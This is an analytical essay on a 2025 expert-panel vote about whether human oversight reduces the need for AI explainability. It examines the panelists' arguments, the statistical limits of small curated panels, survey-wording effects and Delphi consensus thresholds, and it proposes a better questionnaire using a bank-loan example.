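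The organisers describe the 2025 panel as an international group of academics and practitioners. The article quotes 20 of them. At least ten worked for companies, including Standard Chartered, DBS Bank, Nasdaq and Intel Labs, and five worked at universities. Most of the others came from non-profit bodies such as ForHumanity. The 77% comes only from this panel. The organisers also ran a much larger survey of executives that spring, with 1,221 responses, but it asked how far organisations were addressing responsible AI.

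The article's subtitle on MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Technology* page describes a debate about whether oversight can "replace the need" for explainability. The panel voted on a weaker claim, that oversight reduces that need.

### Why most of the panel disagreed

Some members argued that oversight and explainability serve different purposes. Rainer Hoffmann of the German energy company EnBW pointed out that explanations also help developers find faults, regulators check compliance and managers control risk. A loan officer who corrects wrong refusals doesn't help them with any of these tasks. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University called oversight an immediate safeguard against operational risks, and thought explainability had deeper and more lasting value because it supports trust and good governance.

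This is a good argument against the claim that oversight removes the need for explanations, but a weaker one against the statement the panel voted on. Oversight and explanations have overlapping uses, since a bank can use both to prevent wrong refusals. If its officers get better at catching errors, explanations have fewer errors left to prevent, even if regulators need explanations as much as before.

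A second group of members, including Linda Leopold of H&M, argued that oversight relies on explanations. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that a human who can't see how a system reaches its conclusions becomes "a rubber stamp". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore thought that opacity could turn reviewers into rubber stamps over time. Ben Dias of IAG expected explanations to help people identify outliers and errors, and Belona Sonna of the Australian National University expected them to help people find bias.

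Experiments have tested several of these predictions about what reviewers will do. People often accept wrong answers when they see no reasons, as Gupta says, but lay people in the skin-cancer experiment accepted even more when they could read an explanation. Sonna's prediction has better support, since Chan's participants overrode more recommendations once they saw that the AI penalised women and borrowers who were not white.

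Richard Benjamins of RAIght.ai argued that because AI systems make mistakes, it "does not feel professionally correct" for a doctor to accept a diagnosis without understanding the reason for it. Many doctors would probably agree, though they also prescribe lithium without knowing exactly why it works. Benjamins's rule makes more sense if "the reason" means the evidence for the diagnosis in this patient, such as a shadow on a scan, which a doctor can check without understanding the model.

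Douglas Hamilton of Nasdaq said that people want "satisfying explanations" that match their gut feeling or expertise, but AI systems often give strictly computational ones. This could count against explanations, because although a satisfying explanation is easier to use, it is also more likely to persuade a reviewer who ought to object.

Another panelist, Chow, went further than most and argued that more human oversight may increase the need for explainability. This could happen if more people have to use the explanations. For example, if a bank's officers went from reviewing 5% of refusals to reviewing all of them, they would need reasons they could check for 20 times as many files. A bank that only audited overall error rates could manage with far fewer explanations.

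The third kind of reason concerns the people affected by decisions. Renato Leite Monteiro of the technology group e& said that explainability lets individuals understand and challenge automated decisions, and that it reflects values such as autonomy and due process, which go beyond helping reviewers. Bioni called a similar idea "informational due process". Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity thought that describing a system's basic logic and possible consequences in plain language was "the right thing to do".

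Experiments on catch rates can't refute this reason, because it would apply even if reviewers never made a mistake. But someone who accepts it could think an officer's own reasons are enough.

Several members also mentioned trust. Idoia Salazar of the Spanish organisation OdiseIA said that trust can't rest on human monitoring alone, and Dias said that systems must be explainable to earn their users' trust. But trust is only useful if the system is trustworthy, and people in the skin-cancer experiment were poor judges of the written explanations.

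### Doubts about explainability

Katia Walsh, a panellist from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, doubted that organisations could get the explanations they want. She called AI explainability "a fallacy" because, she said, AI systems now rival the human brain in complexity.

Walsh had given a fuller argument when the organisers asked an earlier panel about the EU's AI Act. In her answer, published by MIT Sloan Management Review, she supported the Act in general but thought its transparency requirement was "set up to fail". She argued that people's decisions aren't transparent either, and that AI will only get more complex. She suggested other ways to reduce bias and increase fairness, including more diverse data, humans in the loop, stress tests of accuracy and bias, and checks by other machines.

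Her position is close to the case for tested accuracy and human review and has the same gap, since an applicant wouldn't learn from stress tests why the bank refused their application.

Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki was more moderate. He said explainability comes in many forms and sometimes means clearly describing how a system behaves. But he thought many modern systems had become "way too complex for us to cling to this type of explainability". Chesterman, who saw oversight and explainability as reinforcing each other, also accepted that explanations can involve trade-offs in complexity and performance.

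David Hardoon's advice to specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose suggests that a single vote can hide several answers.

Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, who rejected the statement, said that oversight is essential but "doesn't take away the need for explainability", since it is harder to correct a system without understanding how it decides. Where explanation is impossible, though, she wanted to rely on strong oversight and expertise in the field to keep things on track.

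These views are consistent if a need can remain when nobody can meet it. Suppose a bank can't explain its model's estimates. Lefaivre Škopac would want an experienced officer to check each file especially carefully. The officer might prevent most of the wrong refusals, but the applicants still wouldn't know how the model assessed them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would say the officer compensates for insufficient explainability. The practical advice is almost the same, although one side says the need remains and the other says regulators can accept less.

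The organisers' own recommendations are also more flexible than one might expect from the 77%. They think reviewers should always read the explanation in some cases, such as a counterintuitive medical diagnosis, and less often in others, such as pricing or stock management. They warn against "explainability theater" and write that overemphasising explainability where practical limits restrict it can create a false sense of control.

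They also recommend measures that don't require explaining the model's reasoning. One is to compare how often reviewers reject outputs in practice with how often they did so in testing. If loan officers rejected 8% of recommendations during a trial but reject 1% a year later, the bank has reason to investigate whether the model has improved or the officers have stopped checking.

### The same series in 2026

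According to Career Ahead's *Beyond Verification*, 84% of the series members who voted a year later agreed that responsible AI efforts fail unless organisations cultivate the human expertise to check what AI systems produce.

That result is consistent with the one from 2025, because an expert can think both that AI needs skilled human checkers and that those checkers need explanations. Members could agree with the 2026 statement without choosing between oversight and explanations, so their agreement isn't evidence that they had come to see oversight as a substitute.

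Öykü Işık objected that the main value of AI is its speed and scale, and that relying too much on human judgement could create bottlenecks. If a company's system produces 100,000 outputs a day and each takes two minutes to check, the company needs about 476 people working seven-hour days. The objection applies to explainability too, because reading an explanation for each output would take even longer.

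Career Ahead describes selective checking as a compromise, with experts concentrating on unusual and high-stakes cases. This would again leave nobody looking for mistakes in routine cases.

The series also produced a similar majority on a less closely related subject. Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact* reports that nearly 80% of the 2026 panel thought responsible AI practices should address effects on workers. Bioni, who strongly agreed, wanted workers to have access to information about automated decision-making systems and suggested that unions could negotiate for it. A delivery driver whose app ranks drivers and allocates shifts could use this information much as a refused applicant would. Bioni's proposal would give it to workers as a group, which may suit people who are reluctant to challenge their employer alone.

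### What AI researchers expected

The panelists mostly said what organisations ought to do. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran a much larger survey, asking 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues what they thought would be possible. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The researchers defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. A faithful explanation would meet that definition even if the decision was wrong. Most respondents thought users were unlikely to be able to know the true reasons, and only 20% gave it better than even odds.

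This forecast supports Walsh's and Roos's doubts about what is feasible, but it doesn't determine what a bank should do. A bank that expects no faithful explanations by 2028 could follow Lefaivre Škopac and strengthen its oversight, or follow Rudin and refuse to use such models for loans at all.

The respondents also made their forecast before reasoning models became common. Progress in interpretability since then might have made them more optimistic, and the declining reliability of chains of thought might have made them less so.

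A more recent survey, MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* (2026), asks which AI risks could cause the most harm in the next five years, and highlights competitive pressure and dangerous AI capabilities. It covers risks in general and does not compare safeguards. Still, competitive pressure could weaken both human oversight and explainability, because a bank competing with its rivals has a motive to shorten reviews and to use a model before anyone understands it.

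### Executives on their own companies

Even before the current generation of language models, some companies were using models they could not explain. In 2021 the analytics company FICO sponsored *The State of Responsible AI*, for which the research firm Corinium surveyed 100 executives who worked on AI. Of these executives, 65% said their company could not explain how specific model decisions or predictions were made.

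FICO sells software for building and explaining such models, so it benefits if executives think their companies have a problem. The figure also covers what companies could do, not whether the executives thought human oversight made up for the missing explanations. Still, it suggests that Lefaivre Škopac's difficult case, in which reviewers have to manage without an explanation, may be common.

### A consensus in medicine

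*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline published in the *BMJ*, sets out what 117 experts from 50 countries agreed that trustworthy medical AI requires. They reached agreement through repeated rounds of feedback, so the guideline is a negotiated text rather than a count of separate opinions, and it gives a more detailed position than a vote on one sentence could.

The guideline has six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The experts put human oversight under usability and recommend that developers set up ways for people to supervise a tool. Explainability is a separate principle, so a hospital can't meet it just by having a doctor review the outputs.

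But the experts recommend that developers first work out with doctors and other users whether a tool needs an explanation at all. If it does, the developers should settle what the explanation is for and whether it should describe the whole model or a single output. This is close to Hardoon's advice. A tool for detecting fractures might therefore need a different kind of explanation from one that recommends chemotherapy, or none.

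Under the guideline, developers should also check whether an explanation is correct and then study how it affects the people who use it, including whether it makes doctors rely too heavily on the AI.

These experts therefore agree with most of the 2025 panel that oversight and explainability are separate requirements. They differ from panel members such as Gupta and Salazar, who described oversight without explanations as superficial, because the guideline allows doctors to supervise some tools without explanations.

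### What the public chooses

Researchers have also asked members of the public how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 non-experts for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Participants wanted AI to be interpretable regardless of its level of autonomy, even when a person made more of the decision. This agrees with the majority view of the panel.

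The respondents also thought interpretability mattered more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, those were the same conditions in which they put accuracy first. Someone can think it very important that a transplant decision be explained and still prefer the system that saves more patients.

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer and colleagues (2021) found that whether people prefer accuracy or explainability also depends on the type of decision. They convened two citizens' juries of 18 people each in England. Over several days, the jurors heard from specialists, discussed four uses of AI and chose between more accurate systems and more explainable ones.

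The jurors favoured accuracy over explanations for the two medical uses, diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients. They valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for the other two, screening job applicants and deciding which offenders to send to rehabilitation.

The jurors' choices fit the arguments about planning and contesting decisions, which apply far more to a rejected job applicant than to a patient having a stroke. None of the jurors' four cases involved a loan, but a refused borrower is in much the same position as the job applicant.

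## What the survey percentages can and cannot show

In the 2025 panel, 77% rejected the statement "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems". How far that figure reflects the views of experts in general depends on how many people voted, how the organisers chose them and how each of them understood the statement.

### How much 30 votes can show

The article doesn't give the number of votes. If all 30 panelists voted, each vote accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so one person could have changed the result from 77% to 73% or 80%. But 20 votes out of 26 would also round to 77%. The organisers have sometimes published counts. *Why Top Management Should Focus on Responsible AI* (Kiron, Renieris and Mills, 2022) reported an earlier vote as 18 out of 21.

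Statisticians often describe the uncertainty in a small random sample with a 95% confidence interval. One version that works well for small samples is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of votes, n is the number of voters and z is 1.96. With p = 23/30 and n = 30, the interval runs from about 59% to 88%. So even if the panelists were a random sample of AI experts, the vote would be compatible with anything from a modest to an overwhelming majority among those experts.

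The 30 panelists were not a random sample. MIT Sloan Management Review describes its panels as "smaller, curated expert panels". The interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, so it does not apply here. The 77% describes these 30 people with no sampling error, but nobody can calculate its error as an estimate of what AI experts in general think.

That error could be large. Suppose one in five AI experts specialises in responsible AI, and 80% of these specialists reject the statement, compared with 50% of other experts. Then 56% of all AI experts reject it. But if specialists make up 90% of a panel, 77% of the panel will reject it. Inviting 3,000 people in the same way would narrow the interval to about 1.5 points on either side of 77%, but the result would still be 21 points too high.

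A reader who confused the panel with the separate survey of 1,221 executives would calculate an interval of roughly 75% to 79% and think the result far more precise than it is. The two are easy to confuse because the series often presents a panel and a survey together. In 2022, for example, Kiron and colleagues reported that 86% of their panel wanted responsible AI on top management's agenda, and that 82% of surveyed managers at companies with revenues of at least $100 million agreed.

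### What "effective" and "need" might mean

Some experts may have rejected the statement because of what they mean by "effective". Sterz and colleagues, for instance, count oversight as effective only if the overseer knows enough to recognise a wrong output. Someone who thinks that only explanations can provide this knowledge will take "effective oversight" to mean oversight by people who have explanations, so for this person the statement is false by definition.

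Linda Leopold's comment that effective oversight "actually relies on" explainability could be a definition of this kind, or a prediction that officers without explanations will miss more errors, which an experiment could refute. The vote totals don't separate definitions from predictions.

"Reduces the need" is just as unclear, because it leaves open whose need is reduced and by how much. An expert might think that loan officers who have proved they can catch errors need less detailed explanations, but that a refused applicant needs reasons however good the officer is. She might also think that developers need more explanations when officers are good, because developers have to trace the faults that officers report, and good officers report more of them.

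| How she reads the statement | Her answer |
|---|---|
| The officer needs less explanation | Agree |
| The applicant needs less explanation | Strongly disagree |
| Everyone involved, taken together, needs less explanation | Neither agree nor disagree |

Her beliefs are the same in all three rows. If all 30 panelists shared them, but 23 thought of applicants and seven thought of officers, 77% would be against the statement, and the panel would appear divided even though its members agreed.

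### What a "disagree" can hide

People can also disagree with a statement for opposite reasons. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) gives the example "I am generally a happy person". Someone might disagree because they are unhappy, because they are neither happy nor unhappy, or because they are always happy and find "generally" too weak.

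The same is true of the statement about oversight. One expert might reject it because they think oversight leaves the need for explanations unchanged, and another because they think oversight increases that need, as Chow suggested. A third might reject it because they think good oversight removes the need altogether, so "reduces" is too weak. This third view is the opposite of what the organisers concluded from the result.

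Another well-known weakness of the agree-disagree format is that some people tend to agree with almost any statement. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and Saris and colleagues cite more than a hundred studies showing it. Some people agree to be polite, and some because they assume the researchers believe the statement. Others save effort by looking for reasons to agree and stopping when they find one. Acquiescence cannot explain why most of the panel disagreed. If it affected the vote at all, it lowered the 77%.

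To avoid these problems, researchers can ask directly about what they want to measure. Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in surveys across 14 European countries. Some people had to agree or disagree that doctors "usually" or "rarely" discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. The direct version asked how often doctors do so, with answers from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". The researchers estimated that people's actual opinions accounted for 74% of the variation in answers to the direct version, compared with 37% for "usually" and 20% for "rarely".

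The direct version did badly, at 21%, on the question of how often doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Saris and colleagues suspect that people didn't know the answer. Better wording can't help people answer questions about something they have had no chance to observe, and many AI experts may never have seen how often a reviewer misses errors.

Researchers also disagree about how much the agree/disagree format matters. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) finds little evidence that direct questions produce better data, so the format alone is a reason to treat a vote with caution, but not to dismiss it. Whichever study is right, a "disagree" still doesn't show what the person believes instead.

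The 77% also combines "disagree" with "strongly disagree", so it would be the same whether all 23 panel members disagreed mildly or strongly. How researchers group neutral answers can matter even more. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) asked European AI experts whether safety concerns would soon lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models. It reports a "high" consensus of 82% for "neutral to unlikely", but half of those people had chosen the neutral answer. If four of the seven remaining members of the 2025 panel were neutral, counting them with those who disagreed would raise the 77% to 90%.

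### How far wording moves AI experts

The wording of a question affects even AI experts' answers. In their survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group answered the same question about every occupation, and its forecast reached 50% only in 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

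The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. The year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task was 17 years away when researchers had to name the year, but 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in this series, found similar effects in all its prediction questions.

Some answers were logically inconsistent across groups. The median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of power, was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction or a similar loss of power.

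Wording doesn't always change survey answers. Adding an example about bias to the definition of AI safety research did not significantly change how many people wanted more of it. Most of the large wording effects were on forecasts of distant events, and people may have less firm opinions about those than about oversight. The 2025 panel voted on only one version of its statement, so nobody knows how much another version would have changed the result.

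### Who the experts are and where their opinions come from

In seven other votes from the same series, the majority ranged from 72% to 86% and always took the side that gave responsible AI more importance. For example, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust* reports that 84% wanted companies to have to tell customers about their use of AI. In *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies*, 72% disagreed that international standards were already sufficiently aligned. Bobmorris.biz's *Do We Need Humanlike AI?* reports that nearly 80% thought responsible governance requires questioning whether overly humanlike AI is necessary.

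Compared with these votes, 77% is an ordinary result. The percentages cannot show whether the panelists judged each statement well or the organisers invited people who were already inclined to support such measures.

Respondents' employers and professions can affect a result in the same way. In the study by Ojanen and colleagues, 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one of the 19 people in that round worked in industry. Industry was much better represented on the 2025 panel, but its organisers sought experts in AI strategy, who are more likely to write policies for reviewers than to review 200 loan files a day.

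Small groups within the panel also can't be compared reliably. If four of five academics and three of five people from non-profit bodies had rejected the statement, the difference would be a single vote. Even large surveys can be unreliable about small groups. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (*Surveys Considered Harmful?*, 2024) describe "nationally representative" British surveys that put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% in one case and 6% in another. They also reviewed 44 papers based on public surveys about AI and found that 14 claimed to have representative samples but used the term inconsistently.

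Thirty votes may also contain less information than they seem to, because experts read the same laws, reports and colleagues. Wright notes that organisations often see explanations as a safeguard against blind reliance on AI. If many panelists absorbed this view from the same guidance, their votes partly repeat one another. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss:

equivalent number of independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

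Here r is the average correlation between two people's votes caused by such shared influences. With an r of 0.2, a panel of 30 votes gives about as much information as 4.4 independent votes. Nobody has measured r for this panel. Experts may also agree because they have each examined good evidence.

### Facts and values in one vote

People can reject the 2025 statement because of a factual belief, such as that officers miss more errors without explanations, or because of a value, such as that the bank owes every refused applicant a reason. More data could change the minds of the first group but probably not the second.

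Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They describe the experts' disagreements about who is vulnerable to a risk as largely factual, so better evidence could in principle settle them. Disagreements about who is responsible for dealing with the risk were largely about values, such as how much blame belongs to a company that only supplied the computing power.

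Ojanen and colleagues asked separately how likely and how desirable each development was. Among their experts, 86% thought it desirable to have strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. Similarly, 82% of the managers in the 2022 survey thought responsible AI should be on top management's agenda, but only half said it was. A survey that asked only whether responsible AI is "a priority" could have produced either figure.

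### What economists' panels do better

Economists have used panels like this for longer. The Clark Center's US Economic Experts Panel and its European counterpart regularly poll more than 80 economists on statements about policy. According to the Chicago Maroon, members can agree, disagree or say they are uncertain, and they rate their confidence. The centre publishes their votes under their names, with any comments.

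In 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review told readers that they could see every panelist's response and comments below each article. People who quote only the percentage leave this information out. Confidence ratings would add more information. If the 23 panelists who rejected the statement had rated their confidence at 3 out of 10 and the other seven had rated theirs at 9, a count weighted by confidence would put only 52% against it.

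Since September 2022 the Clark Center has also used only two words to describe the size of an effect. A "measurable" effect has a clear direction, and a "substantial" one is large enough to matter. Under this rule, the 2025 organisers would have had to choose between "measurably reduces" and "substantially reduces", and some panelists might have accepted the first and rejected the second.

The economists' votes also help show when agreement is worth more. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) found broad agreement on the panel, particularly on questions that many researchers had already studied. According to Gordon and Dahl's summary of their work, disagreement was much more common where there was little or no research. They also found no opposing camps. This is how votes should look if opinions follow the evidence, although economists who read the same research could also share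 its mistakes.

But publishing panelists' names and confidence levels doesn't make a panel representative. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects that Gordon and Dahl present agreement among 41 selected economists as agreement among economists in general. It cites a survey of economics professors in which Democratic and Republican voters often gave different answers. Confident panelists can also be wrong, and people may hesitate to give an unpopular answer under their own names.

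### What Delphi studies do better

A Delphi study asks experts the same questions in several rounds. After each round, the organisers show everyone the group's anonymised answers, often with the reasons for them, and the experts can revise their own. This would have helped with the 2025 statement, because an expert who had thought only of loan officers could have read a comment about applicants and reconsidered.

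Many Delphi studies also decide beforehand how much agreement counts as consensus, so that the organisers can't choose a threshold to suit the result. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* required 75%, which it describes as the median threshold in a review of 100 Delphi studies. For consensus, its experts had to accept both a statement and the evidence for it. *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* used 80%. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* used 85% because its panel was small, and had its experts vote again on statements with 70% to 85% agreement.

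The 2025 result, 23 votes out of 30, would just pass the first of these thresholds, miss the second by one vote, and go to another round under the third. Ojanen and colleagues would call it a "medium" consensus. For questions about vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues used a stricter rule that required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% to be exactly on it. That rule can't be applied to a figure that merges two answers.

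Consensus thresholds vary so much that "the experts reached consensus" means little unless the threshold is given. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* (Niederberger and Spranger, 2020) examined 12 reviews of Delphi studies and found thresholds from 20% to 100%. In one review, 89% of the studies had defined consensus in advance, but in three others fewer than half had.

The choice of experts also matters. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* divided 50 experts on RNA-based medicines into two groups. In the first round, with the same 75% threshold, one group reached consensus on 20 of 28 statements and the other on 13. The second group seems to have been more critical from the start.

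Repeated rounds can also produce agreement without adding knowledge. Some experts change their answers because they have read a good argument, but others may just move towards the majority. Niederberger and Spranger warn that the method can favour the views of a dominant school of thought, and that readers seldom learn who disagreed with a consensus or why. They also cite a US health agency that ranked Delphi studies as the weakest kind of evidence about cause and effect, which is what we need evidence about to know whether explanations help officers catch errors.

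### What the panel's agreement is evidence of

Experiments are better evidence than a vote on whether explanations help reviewers catch errors, and some have found that explanations make reviewers catch fewer. Panelists who know these results are partly repeating them, while the rest are making a prediction that others have started to test.

How much the vote should change anyone's mind depends on how the panel would have voted if the statement were true. Suppose that a panel like this had a 90% chance of rejecting a false statement about oversight, but also a 60% chance of rejecting a true one because its members strongly favour explanations. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that the statement is false at 60%:

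0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

If the panel was as likely to reject a true statement as a false one, its vote should not change anyone's mind.

Experts know more than most people about what is possible and what the law requires, but they have no special authority over how much accuracy a bank should give up to be able to explain its decision to an applicant. On that question, a good argument from one panelist should count for more than the number of panelists who agree with it.

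Such panels are still worth listening to. Experiments usually study one task for less than an hour, while many panelists have spent years deploying AI in banks, hospitals and public agencies. They may know that officers stop opening explanations after a month, or that managers discourage overrides. Organisers can also gather their views in weeks, before anyone has designed a trial for a new kind of system. Data Privacy Brasil's version of the 2025 article, for example, recommends training reviewers in how AI systems fail, because knowing the subject is not enough, and researchers could test that advice.

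Grace and colleagues take a similar view of their own survey. They don't regard AI researchers' forecasts as a reliable guide to the truth, but they think few people are better placed to make an educated guess. The 2025 panel's comments are likewise most useful as a source of explanations to test and problems to look for. Comments from the seven people who did not reject the statement are just as useful, since they may have seen cases where oversight worked without explanations.

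### A better questionnaire

A better survey would describe one case and ask about each part of the dispute separately. It could begin like this:

*A bank uses a large neural network to recommend approving or refusing loans of up to £10,000. A loan officer checks every recommendation without seeing an explanation. In a test with planted errors, the officers corrected 70% of the wrong recommendations and wrongly changed 2% of the correct ones. Below, "explanation" means an accurate account of the factors that most affected the model's output. It does not mean that the output was right.*

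The test results say what "effective" means without assuming that the officers have explanations. The last sentence borrows a clarification from Grace and colleagues' question about "true reasons". Five items could follow:

1. **The officer.** If the officers also saw an explanation, how many wrong recommendations would they correct? *(At least 10 fewer in every 100; about the same; at least 10 more in every 100; don't know)*
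2. **The regulator.** How much should the bank have to show the regulator about how the model works? *(Nothing beyond its test results; a general description; an explanation of any single output on request; full technical access)*
3. **The applicant.** When an officer confirms a refusal, what should the bank have to tell the applicant? *(Only the decision; the officer's reasons; an explanation of the model's output; both the reasons and the explanation)*
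4. **Feasibility.** For what share of this model's outputs could today's methods produce such an explanation? *(0–25%; 26–50%; 51–75%; 76–100%; don't know)*
5. **Grounds.** For each answer above, how confident are you from 0 to 10, and what is it mainly based on? *(Experiments; your own work with such systems; the law; a moral principle; a general impression)*

The first and fourth items are factual, so later research could show who was right. The second and third are about values, and they distinguish between the people whose needs the 2025 statement combined.

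The organisers could also test indirectly whether experts think oversight reduces the need for explanations. They could tell a randomly chosen half of the experts that the officers corrected 70% of the wrong recommendations, and the other half that it was only 30%. If experts think that better oversight reduces the need, the first half should ask for less explanation in the second and third items. If, say, 50% of one half would choose an answer and 70% of the other, the survey would need about 90 experts in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The organisers should draw them at random from a defined list that includes working loan officers.
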